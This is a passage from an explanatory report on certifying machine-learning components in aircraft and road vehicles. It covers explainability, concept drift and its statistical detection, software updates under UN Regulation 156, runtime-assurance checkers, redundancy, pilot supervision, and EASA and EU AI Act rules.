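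Traceability covers every piece of code, whereas explanations usually cover one output at a time. If engineers examine 300 randomly chosen images and find no reliance on old edge lines, they can conclude from the 3/n rule only that such reliance affects at most about 1 percent of images, and only if the explanations are faithful. Examining 10,000 images at a minute each would take 167 hours. Explanations are much better for finding unintended behaviour than for ruling it out, although EASA wants them to help show its absence.

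Other kinds of evidence could fill part of the gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents formal verification as a response to the limits of statistical testing. EASA treats learning assurance, the planned work on data, training and verification, as a precondition for explainability. It calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that this work provides, so an explanation can add to the work but not replace it.

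Some engineers think certification should be based only on a system's behaviour. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, told an industry panel that his company verifies each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever the technology behind it (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The aviation standard's drafters also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds. There is some support for this approach in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that careful evidence of a treatment's effects can matter more than an explanation.

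Test evidence is convincing where tests can show that a component meets its target failure rate. The first machine-learning component that Collins intends to certify calculates the best cruising altitude, and a poor answer would usually just waste fuel. The draft standard excludes components whose failure would be classed as worse than "major". No feasible test is long enough to show that a runway detector meets a target of 10⁻⁹. Knowing how the network works would be most valuable in such cases, because it might justify conclusions about landing approaches that were not tested.

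*Explainable AI* (2026) argues for explanation by comparing it with structural inspection, though it concedes that a perfect model would not need explaining. When inspectors find a crack in a wing, engineers can use its length and the expected loads to estimate how many more flights the wing will survive. But nobody has a comparable theory for turning a saliency map into a failure rate.

### Rudin's case for readable models

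The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed that interpretable models are less accurate. A short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

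The data in that example has a few meaningful columns, but a single pixel in an image means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so a person can look at the matches. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ordinary image compression could make such a classifier match parts that a person would see as unrelated.

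Readable models do not always improve judgement either. In experiments on predicting apartment prices, also published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see inside a simple model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The controllers puzzled by Hawk had a similar difficulty with an agent built from explicit rules.

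Rudin's argument for readable models still holds for any function that such a model performs well enough, because reviewers can examine the model itself. No known readable model finds runways in camera images as reliably as a neural network, but developers can still apply her advice to the rest of the system by keeping the opaque part small. The runway detector's network, for example, outputs only the runway's four corners. If it steered the aircraft directly from pixels, reviewers would have no intermediate result to check.

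### Explanations that lead to tests

Explanations of the network are useful to developers and investigators because they can test a suspected cause by changing the image and running the detector again. An authority should ask makers to test their explanations in the same way. If the makers claim that their detector relies on the white edge lines and not on the grass beside them, changing the grass to sand should move the corners by no more than two pixels, and erasing the lines should make the detector report that it has found no runway. The makers can run both tests on thousands of images and then test the detector in flight at a desert airport. If the claim holds, the authority has evidence that the original test score did not provide. Heat maps alone, even if they highlight the edge lines, would reassure the authority without giving it new evidence that the detector is safe.

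## Concept drift and updates after approval

The detector's weights stay fixed after approval, but its operating conditions change as airports repaint their markings, cameras age and airlines open new routes. The sixth premise of the safety argument is that these changes stay too small to make the evidence used for approval misleading. If that premise is false, the detector can become unsafe.

Statisticians describe the situation with P(x, y), the probability that an input x occurs together with the correct output y. They can split it in two ways:

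P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

| Type of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), while P(y given x) stays the same | An ageing lens turns every image slightly yellow, but the runway's corners are still where the image shows them |
| Label shift | P(y), while P(x given y) stays the same | A network reports whether a runway is under snow, and winters bring more snow days |
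| Concept drift | P(y given x) | A country gives an existing road sign a new meaning |

Label shift changes the best answer for ambiguous images. For example, a pale, blurred image might be 20 times as likely to come from a snowy runway as from a clear one. If 2 percent of runways are under snow, the chance that the image shows a snowy runway is 29 percent. If 10 percent are, the chance is 69 percent. A network trained in mild winters would still classify the image as clear when snow became more common.

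Concept drift can affect the runway detector too. If builders close the first 300 metres of a runway and the airport tells pilots before anyone repaints the lines, the camera image will be the same as last week's, but the aircraft must land further along.

### Tests for drift

The simplest tests compare recent inputs with the training data. The makers could measure the brightness of 10,000 training images and 10,000 recent ones, each from a different landing approach. For every brightness level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of darker images in the two groups. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it signals a change if the shares differ anywhere by more than about 1.9 percentage points. The test needs no labels, but it also raises an alarm when an airline moves its flights to the evening, even if the detector still works well.

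Other tests use the model's outputs. If the snow network recognises 90 percent of snowy runways and wrongly reports snow on 1 percent of clear ones, its makers can calculate the true share of snowy runways from how often it reports snow. When it reports snow on 9.9 percent of runways, the true share is (9.9 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 10 percent. Zachary Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 how to do this for classifiers with many classes. The calculation is valid only if snow still looks the same as it did in training.

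Neither kind of test can reveal concept drift that leaves the distribution of images, P(x), unchanged. Each test calculates a number from the images and raises an alarm if it passes a limit. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of that number. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will therefore still raise an alarm 5 percent of the time, even if the meaning of every road sign has changed. Testing a frozen network's outputs does not help, because the network calculates them from the images, so the change can be detected only by comparing the outputs with correct answers.

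*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes drift monitoring as continuous surveillance of inputs and outputs that should also identify concept drift. Such monitoring can detect concept drift only if the change also alters the images or their frequency, as a new sign design would. For other changes, official notices are a better guide than statistics. Aviation authorities publish most planned changes to airport data on a 28-day cycle, and changes to traffic law are public, but manufacturers need someone to read them.

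### How long detection takes

To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of noticing, the makers need about

n = [(1.64 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

independent labelled cases. For a fleet of 100 aircraft that each land four times a day, a doubled error rate takes this long to notice:

| Error rate per approach | Labelled approaches | Time if every approach has a label |
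|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 20 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 200 days |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 800,000 | 5.5 years |

In each row, the makers expect about eight errors at the old rate and sixteen at the new one, and would raise the alarm at thirteen. The rarer the error, the longer it takes to reach thirteen. If only one approach in a hundred gets a label, the 20 days in the top row become 5.5 years.

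Repeating the test brings more false alarms. A monthly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 46 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Engineers can instead keep a running total that rises by 0.69 after each error, falls by 0.001 after each correct approach and never drops below zero. The total tends to fall at an error rate of 0.1 percent and rise at 0.2 percent. This method detects a large jump in the error rate quickly, but with an alarm limit of 3 it still needs at least five errors to trigger an alarm.

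Checking each airport separately can reveal a local change sooner than testing the whole fleet. If a fleet serves 100 airports equally and one of them repaints its lines, the error rate there might rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. The overall rate would double, and a test on the whole fleet would need 20 days to detect the change. If the makers instead check each airport separately and react to two errors in 30 approaches, they have an 82 percent chance of noticing within about a week. The chance of a false alarm at any of the 100 airports in that time is about 4 percent.

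### Labels in service

The makers can easily label every approach from the aircraft's recorded position and a map of the airport, but the labels are only as current as the map. If the airport has closed part of the runway and the map does not show it, the detector's output will match the label, but both will be wrong.

Carmakers can also use a car's later readings to label its earlier images. A car that misreads a sign at 100 metres, for example, may read it correctly at 10 metres. Drivers also flag possible errors when they take over the steering, but only the errors they notice. Predictions are harder to check when people act on them. If mechanics replace every part that a model predicts will fail, nobody learns which of those parts would have lasted.

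EASA wants systems with learned components to record data for continuous safety monitoring. In its 2026 conference paper, the agency suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. A traffic-detection system may help to settle the details. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

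### Measured drift

Manufacturers publish few figures on drift in vehicles, so the best evidence comes from other fields. For a 2021 benchmark called WILDS, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise types of building and land use in satellite images taken before 2013. It correctly classified 59.7 percent of images of new places from the same years, but only 53.0 percent of images from 2016 onwards. Monitoring only the average would have missed most of the decline in the worst of five world regions, where accuracy fell from 58.3 to 32.3 percent.

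Daniel Vela and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 data sets from fields that included transport, finance and weather. In 91 percent of cases, the models got worse as time passed after training. Most of the data consisted of tables of numbers rather than images, and the study gives no rate of decline that the makers of a runway detector could use. Still, its results make it hard to defend a safety case that assumes conditions will stay the same.

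### Repairing drift

Drift can often be corrected with a smaller change than retraining, one that leaves the network's weights as they were. If the lens has yellowed, mechanics can replace it. If snow has become more common, engineers can multiply the snow network's odds by the ratio of the new odds of snow to the old, which is 5.4 for a rise from 2 to 10 percent. If a sign has a new meaning, and the network only names the sign while ordinary software decides what to do about it, programmers can change one line of a table.

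New markings or a new sign design will usually require retraining, which may correct for the drift but introduce new errors elsewhere. Engineers check ordinary software for such side effects with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. For a learned model, they have to compare the old and new versions case by case.

Suppose the old detector failed on 40 of 10,000 test approaches and the new one fails on 30. The new version may have fixed 25 of the old failures and introduced 15 new ones. If neither version were better, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 8 percent of the time, so the improvement is not yet certain. The makers also have to examine the 15 new failures, and should reject the update if all of them are approaches to wet runways.

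If a comparison of the old and new versions finds no new failures in 10,000 landing approaches, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the update causes new failures in at most about 0.03 percent of approaches. The makers can extend the comparison cheaply by running the new version on aircraft in service without letting it steer. If the versions disagree on 300 of 100,000 approaches, people need to check only those 300, but they will miss errors that both versions make.

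### Partial re-approval

Retraining does not invalidate all of the earlier evidence.

| Evidence | After retraining on new images |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Stands, if the detector's task is the same |
| Operational design domain | Stands, unless the makers add conditions |
| Checks on the data | Stand for the old images; the new ones need their own |
| Tests of the code that runs the network | Stand, if the network's structure is the same |
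| Test results and robustness proofs | Lapse, because they describe the old weights |
| Monitor thresholds and conformal margins | Lapse if they depend on the network's values or errors |

This is the case for partial re-approval, in which an authority reviews only what the change affects. Delay also carries a safety risk. If drift has raised the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the fleet of 100 aircraft makes an extra 0.4 wrong approaches a day. Over a six-month review, that would total about 73, unless the airline stopped using the detector.

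Nobody can predict an update's effect from its size, because changing a few weights can alter many answers while changing all of them may alter hardly any. The impact therefore has to be measured as a change in the model's behaviour. Most of the expensive evidence lapses after an update, so keeping the rest saves some work, but less than it might seem. A manufacturer can save more time by agreeing the tests and pass marks with the authority in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that contain learned models.

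### UN Regulation 156

Road vehicles have had a formal process for updates since January 2021, when UN Regulation 156 entered into force. The regulation is part of the type-approval system, in which an authority approves a representative vehicle and the manufacturer builds others like it. Its Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), defines software as digital data and instructions, so the definition covers a new file of weights even if the code is unchanged.

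The authority begins with the manufacturer's procedures. As VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval agency, explains, assessors review the management system and interview the people involved. A successful manufacturer receives a certificate for up to three years. If it then retrained the network that finds lane markings for a steering assistant, the process would run roughly like this:

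1. Engineers identify the cars that will receive the update, check that it is compatible with their hardware and software, and look for other systems that depend on the steering assistant.
2. They assess whether the update affects an approved system, adds or alters a function, or makes a change that the existing test results no longer cover.
3. If it affects the steering approval, the carmaker seeks an extension or a new approval, and the authority decides whether it needs further tests.
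4. The carmaker changes the software's identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port.
5. The carmaker records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.
6. The car installs the update only if it has enough power to finish. If a wireless installation fails, the car must restore the old version or enter a safe state.

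This is close to impact-based re-approval. The second step is the difficult one for a learned model because, strictly, no old test result covers new weights. Under the regulation, the manufacturer judges how much that matters, with no limit on new failures and no set method for counting them. The process also starts only with an update, so if lane markings change and the manufacturer does nothing, none of these steps takes place.

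Cars already on the road pose another problem because type approval and registration come under different laws. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) called on countries to harmonise their laws so that manufacturers could change approved functions after registration. The UN forum responsible for the regulation has since adopted new rules on the identification numbers by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). A further proposal would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for software in registered cars and avoid repeating tests where possible (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026).

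### Learning in service

A detector that kept learning in flight could adapt to new markings within days, but ED-324/ARP6983 excludes such learning, as did the earlier analysis by Delseny and colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs additional oversight.

The main difficulty with letting a model keep learning in service is that approval applies to a particular set of weights. If each of 100 aircraft landed four times a day and adjusted its own runway detector after every landing, the fleet would have 400 new, untested versions a day. A summer of dry runways could gradually make a detector worse at recognising wet ones. Without reliable labels, it might also train on its own mistakes and become more confident in mistaking old edge lines for current ones. After an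 accident, investigators would need the exact weights in use at the time.

An authority could in principle approve the learning procedure instead of the weights, with fixed limits on how much the output may change. But it would need evidence that every version the procedure can produce is safe, and testing even one version is already very hard. For now, the aircraft can record images and the makers can use them to retrain the model on the ground, then test and freeze each new version before it flies.

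## Limiting what a learned component can do

Freezing the detector's weights stops its errors from changing but does not remove them. The National Academies committee expects that learned perception will never be perfect and concludes that system design has to allow for this. Engineers therefore arrange the rest of the system, mainly in four ways, so that the model's errors cannot cause the worst outcomes.

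| Arrangement | If the model errs | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker with an override | A simple controller takes over | The checker can measure the danger without the model |
| Model used only where a conventional method confirms it | A stored answer or fixed rule replaces the model's | Somebody has a correct answer to compare with |
| Two dissimilar models | Their disagreement blocks the output | They rarely make the same mistake |
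| Human supervisor | A person ignores or corrects the output | The person has time, attention and a view of their own |

### A checker with an override

In runtime assurance, also known as a Simplex architecture, a conventional program monitors an untrusted controller and switches control to a simple, trusted one when the system nears an unsafe state. ASTM publishes a standard practice for using runtime assurance in aircraft.

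Suppose a learned controller sets an aircraft's taxi speed as it approaches a stop line at a surveyed position. The aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 5 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second, it must also allow for the learned controller accelerating as hard as it can until the next check. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that adds about 1.6 metres, so the checker has to brake once less than about 32 metres remain.

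The aircraft then stops in time whatever the network does, even if its weights are random. The proof depends only on the brakes, the speed and the position, all of which engineers can assure by conventional means. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran, 2020) describes a simpler version, in which fixed rules bound a learned output and the system can ignore that output.

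An override can protect people only while it is switched on. The Uber car in the Tempe crash had Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving.

### Collision avoidance with a table in reserve

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, suits the second arrangement because the table that its networks replace already contains the correct advice. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the table:

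1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes, using the values listed in the table as boundaries.
2. For each box, verification programs try to prove that the network can give only advice that the table also gives there.
3. If the proof fails, the engineers store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, a check module looks up the current encounter. If it lies in a stored box, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

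A program that calculates bounds took about 15 minutes to process the boxes. Exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the two best configurations needed 122 and 218 MB for the networks and less than 0.2 MB for the stored entries, compared with about 4 GB for the original tables.

The demonstration covered only a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which reduced the number of boxes from 36.8 billion to 304,000. The speeds they chose are the worst case most of the time, which is reasonable for a trial but not enough for a guarantee. They also compared the hybrid with the original system in simulated encounters, because they thought agreement with the table might not satisfy an authority. Gabreau, Gauffriau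 and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, later turned the argument into patterns for use with the coming aviation standard.

In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applied the idea to HCAS and VCAS, simplified systems for horizontal and vertical advice. Its method runs the networks on every point of a fixed grid and stores the correct advice wherever they are wrong. It trains and tests the networks on the same points because they have to memorise a known table rather than generalise from a sample.

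| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain array with one byte of advice per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

A MiB is about a million bytes. Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. The paper compares their sizes with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but ACAS X is a much fuller system. As the last row shows, engineers could store all the advice for these two grids in an array, without any network, and use less space. The paper estimates that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to 20 MiB, smaller than the array, but the horizontal networks alone take 3.22 MiB.

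The savings should matter more for the real ACAS Xu, which would have around 1.2 billion points in each part of its table. Nobody has yet shown how many corrections its networks would need, and the paper warns against treating the sizes it reports as estimates for a certified product.

The guarantee requires a complete table of correct answers, a finite set of inputs, and a rule for inputs that fall between the grid points. The paper's rule is to use the nearest point. The HCAS grid has points every 9 degrees and, between 7,000 and 13,000 feet, every 2,000 feet. The system therefore treats an aircraft 7,900 feet away and 4 degrees to the right as if it were 7,000 feet away and straight ahead. The original tables interpolate between points instead, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that a poor choice of interpolation can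 cause collisions. The 2021 proofs were stronger in this respect because each covered a whole box of inputs, including those between grid points.

When the conditions hold, the argument for certification is unusually good. EASA asks for limits on the generalisation gap, and that gap is zero on the grid. Even a poor network would pass, though it would need a larger table of corrections. The runway detector cannot use this method because nobody has a table of the correct runway corners for every possible image.

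### Redundancy and shared failures

Aircraft designers often protect a function by duplicating it. Doran distinguishes redundancy with identical networks from redundancy with diverse ones. Comparing two copies of the same network can reveal a computer's arithmetic error, but both copies will make the same learned mistakes, such as following an old edge line. Designers need diverse networks to catch those mistakes.

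Suppose each of two networks fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each network's failures has a cause that affects both. The joint failure rate becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

where p is the failure rate of one network. With β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The second network reduces failures by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. A third would hardly help, because the shared causes would defeat it too.

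Independence would also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about three million trials without failure to show that a system fails at most once in a million demands. If they could assume independence, they would only need to show that each network fails at most once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,700 trials per network after a small adjustment for making two claims. But checking that assumption by counting joint failures would itself take about three million trials.

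The assumption that failures are independent had already proved false for conventional software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported tests of 27 versions of a program, each written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

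Neural networks seem to behave similarly. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, designs and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks always fail together. If two networks each fail at rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail together at rate p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.001 and ρ is 0.60, both fail about six times in 10,000, so the second network prevents only 40 percent of the first one's failures.

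Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero through training, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of an object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but didn't provide the full benefit of independence. They used small images such as handwritten characters and call the evidence preliminary, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to a runway detector that rarely fails. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also describes its work as only a starting point. Still, anyone who claims that two networks fail independently should have to prove it, because low sun on a wet runway makes the same image hard for both to interpret.

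### The runway-sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, based a certification argument on two dissimilar networks. Their system reads airport signs through a camera and could warn pilots, or brake automatically, if an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. They assigned this function level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. They argued that, under established practice, each network need only meet the less demanding level D because the system has two dissimilar channels and a monitor.

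Different people developed the two networks, using different designs and programming languages, and each network learned from images made with a different flight simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both report the same sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 additional objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models instead of the final code. They justified the other five, including traceability and structural coverage, by the use of two networks and a monitor.

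Those five depend on the networks not making the same mistake, and Dmitriev and colleagues report no joint failure rate. They measured how much the networks' boxes overlapped and set the threshold for agreement at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size can be half a width apart and still count as agreeing. They also report a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap scores, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1; their fitted curve implies 0.15. The overlap scores do not measure how often both networks misread the same sign. Both sets of images are also simulated, so an effect missing from both simulators could mislead both networks.

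Requiring agreement also makes missed warnings more likely. If each network independently misses one sign in 100, both detect it only about 98 percent of the time, so the system gives no valid warning for nearly two signs in 100. That suits a system whose false answers are dangerous, but here a missing warning is dangerous too. The system could warn when either network detects a holding sign, but it would then raise more false alarms. When only one network detects a sign, the invalid flag prompts the crew to look for themselves, but they get no such prompt when both networks miss it.

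### Human supervision

The assurance level of the sign reader depends on what the pilots do. Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to a version that only informs pilots who are watching the taxiway, and level A or B to one that guides an aircraft without them. The same network could serve in both versions, but the first gets a lower level because the pilots are supposed to prevent the network's errors from causing harm.

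How much credit the pilots deserve as a safeguard depends on how often they would notice the detector's errors. If the runway detector makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and the pilots miss one such error in ten, the combined rate is one in 10,000. To reach one in a billion, they could miss only one error in a million. No person is that reliable, least of all at watching for something rare, and a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would see such an error about once in five years. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. In the Tempe crash, the operator had stopped watching altogether.

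Pilots and cameras can also fail for the same reasons. Low sun that washes out the camera image can dazzle the pilot, and fog hides the runway from both. Supervision is more convincing when the crew has a definite task and enough time to do it. The airline could require pilots to confirm the runway by eye at a set height and climb away if they can't. This check doesn't depend on pilots noticing an error, but it rules out landings in weather where they can't see the runway.

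### Who checks the checker?

The taxi-speed checker works because distance and speed are easy to measure. A checker for the runway detector would have to locate the runway itself. A simple program that could do this would make the network unnecessary, while a second network would need its own checker. The National Academies committee sees the same problem in functions that detect when a system has left its operating conditions, because these functions may rely on the same error-prone sensing as the system.

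One reply, from *Certified Control* (2021), is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In its proposed design for cars, the complex controller must supply evidence, called a certificate, that its action is safe. A small, formally verified monitor only checks the certificate. With lidar, which measures distances by laser, the controller might submit the measurements that show a clear road, and the monitor would check that they leave no gap large enough to hide an obstacle. For the runway, a program could check that painted lines join the four reported corners and form a plausible runway shape.

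Another check is the limit on how far the corners can move between images. To catch different errors, the system can also compare the camera-based estimate with the aircraft's satellite position and an airport map, or with a radio landing beam where the airport has one.

| Detector's error | Lines and shape | Limit on movement | Satellite position and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners suddenly jump to a hangar wall | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
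| Corners lie on a parallel runway 200 metres away | Missed | Missed if wrong from the start | Caught |
| Corners follow an old edge line six metres away | Missed | Missed if wrong from the start | Missed if within tolerance |
| Corners mark a closed threshold that the map still shows | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The comparison with satellite position is the most useful, but its tolerance must be set carefully. On a runway 45 metres wide, an airliner's wheels stay on the paving if the aircraft is no more than about 18 metres off centre. Suppose the satellite position is accurate to 7 metres and the detector is normally accurate to 2. The check must then allow the two to differ by up to 9 metres, or it will sometimes reject correct answers. A wrong answer that passes can be off by at most 9 + 7 = 16 metres, so the aircraft stays on the runway.

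The satellite position alone would have kept the error to 7 metres. Any check against a reference has this limit, because the worst error that passes can never be smaller than the reference's own worst error. The detector still improves accuracy on ordinary approaches, but it adds safety only when the satellite position is wrong, for instance because someone is transmitting false signals. The two sources then disagree and the crew climbs away.

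If the satellite position is dangerously wrong on one approach in 100,000 and the detector on one in 1,000, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million approaches. The errors would also have to be similar in size and direction to go unnoticed. Independence is much more plausible here than for two networks that share a camera, because glare and false satellite signals each affect only one of the two systems. The map is the obvious shared cause of failure, since an error in it could mislead both the detector and the check if the makers also used it to label the training images.

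The objection is stronger for tasks with no second source of information. No map shows where pedestrians are, though radar or lidar can detect that something is in the road and trigger the brakes without identifying it. Neither sensor can detect whether a traffic light is red. For uncertain objects, the National Academies committee recommends more cautious behaviour, such as slowing down to get a better look, turning up the headlights or leaving a wide margin. But this works only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and a network that confidently mistakes red for green would not trigger the cautious behaviour.

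## Rules for aviation

As of October 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a finished standard for learned components in aircraft. Authorities use draft guidance to agree with each applicant separately on the evidence needed. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call the European approach "top-down, standards-first" and the American one "bottom-up, applications-first". Their employers, Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want to certify such components.

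### EASA's guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper affects a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a feature that existing rules do not cover. The paper is not law, and EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance.

The agency classifies systems by how much they do without a person. EASA now distinguishes four levels, which the runway detector could reach in different uses:

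| Level | What the system does | Possible use of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts recorded images after the flight |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Draws the runway's corners on a display |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Guides the autopilot while pilots watch |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Guides a cargo aircraft with nobody on board |

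These levels are separate from the assurance levels, which depend on how serious a failure would be. A Level 1 display could still need a demanding assurance level if pilots relied on it to descend through cloud. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence an applicant must provide.

The evidence follows the W-shaped process, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list some of the agency's numbered objectives for that process. The last column shows where the runway detector's makers would have trouble.

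| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define the required data quality and check the data against it | Nobody has an agreed measure of completeness |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | An average can hide failures on wet runways |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it | Training software changes often |
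| LM-04 | Put a number on how well the model generalises | Mathematical bounds are too loose for deep networks |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion has not made the model worse | Smaller weights can change the output |

As Werner and colleagues point out, EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. This lets applicants adopt better methods as researchers develop them. But the makers of the detector can learn how many approaches they must fly, or how tight a bound must be, only by discussing it with the agency. Certification Review Items are normally confidential, so the next applicant may have to start again.

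EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The agency had noticed in 2024 that strict safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards such rule-based methods. The third issue is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, and the agency is now turning the guidance into formal rules.

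### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

Those formal rules are partly a response to the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Manufacturers of some products, such as lifts, have to meet these requirements directly. For products under the road vehicle, railway, shipping and aviation laws listed in Section B of Annex I, the Act instead leaves the technical requirements to the transport rules. It also amends the transport laws so that whoever writes new detailed rules under them must take Chapter III, Section 2 into account. Article 108 does this for the regulation under which EASA works, and covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. Articles 106, 107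 and 109 do the same for trains and road vehicles.

A carmaker with a learned pedestrian detector therefore answers to the authority that approves its vehicles, and the makers of the runway detector answer to EASA. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the rule-writers some freedom. For example, the Act requires human oversight, and aviation rules can turn that into specific duties for a crew four seconds from the runway threshold.

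The European Union's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates matter less for aircraft than for lifts, because an aircraft maker's technical duties depend on when EASA completes its own rules.

### The proposed European rules

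EASA published the first part of those rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2. The specifications apply to any kind of aviation system.

Halldale asked the agency what they require. Applicants would have to:

- define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training, validation and test data represent them;
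- keep those sets of data independent, trace where the data came from and check the labels;
- verify performance and robustness, including what the system does with data from outside its intended conditions;
- give operators explanations that let them understand the system's limits and step in safely;
- set measurable performance indicators for service, detect deviations and keep records for investigators.

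The proposal also limits how critical a learned component may be and prohibits learning in operation. Most of this is already in the concept papers, but the proposal would turn objectives that applicants once negotiated into requirements that every applicant can read in advance. The requirements would still not specify how much data is enough.

Some of the requirements go beyond safety. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025, matches the agency's ethical objectives to articles of the Act, for instance by linking unfair bias to the article on data. The FAA leaves ethics out of its plans, which it considers beyond its legal powers, but treats bias as a safety problem when it affects what a system does. Its example is a pilot health monitor that works less well for some ethnic groups.

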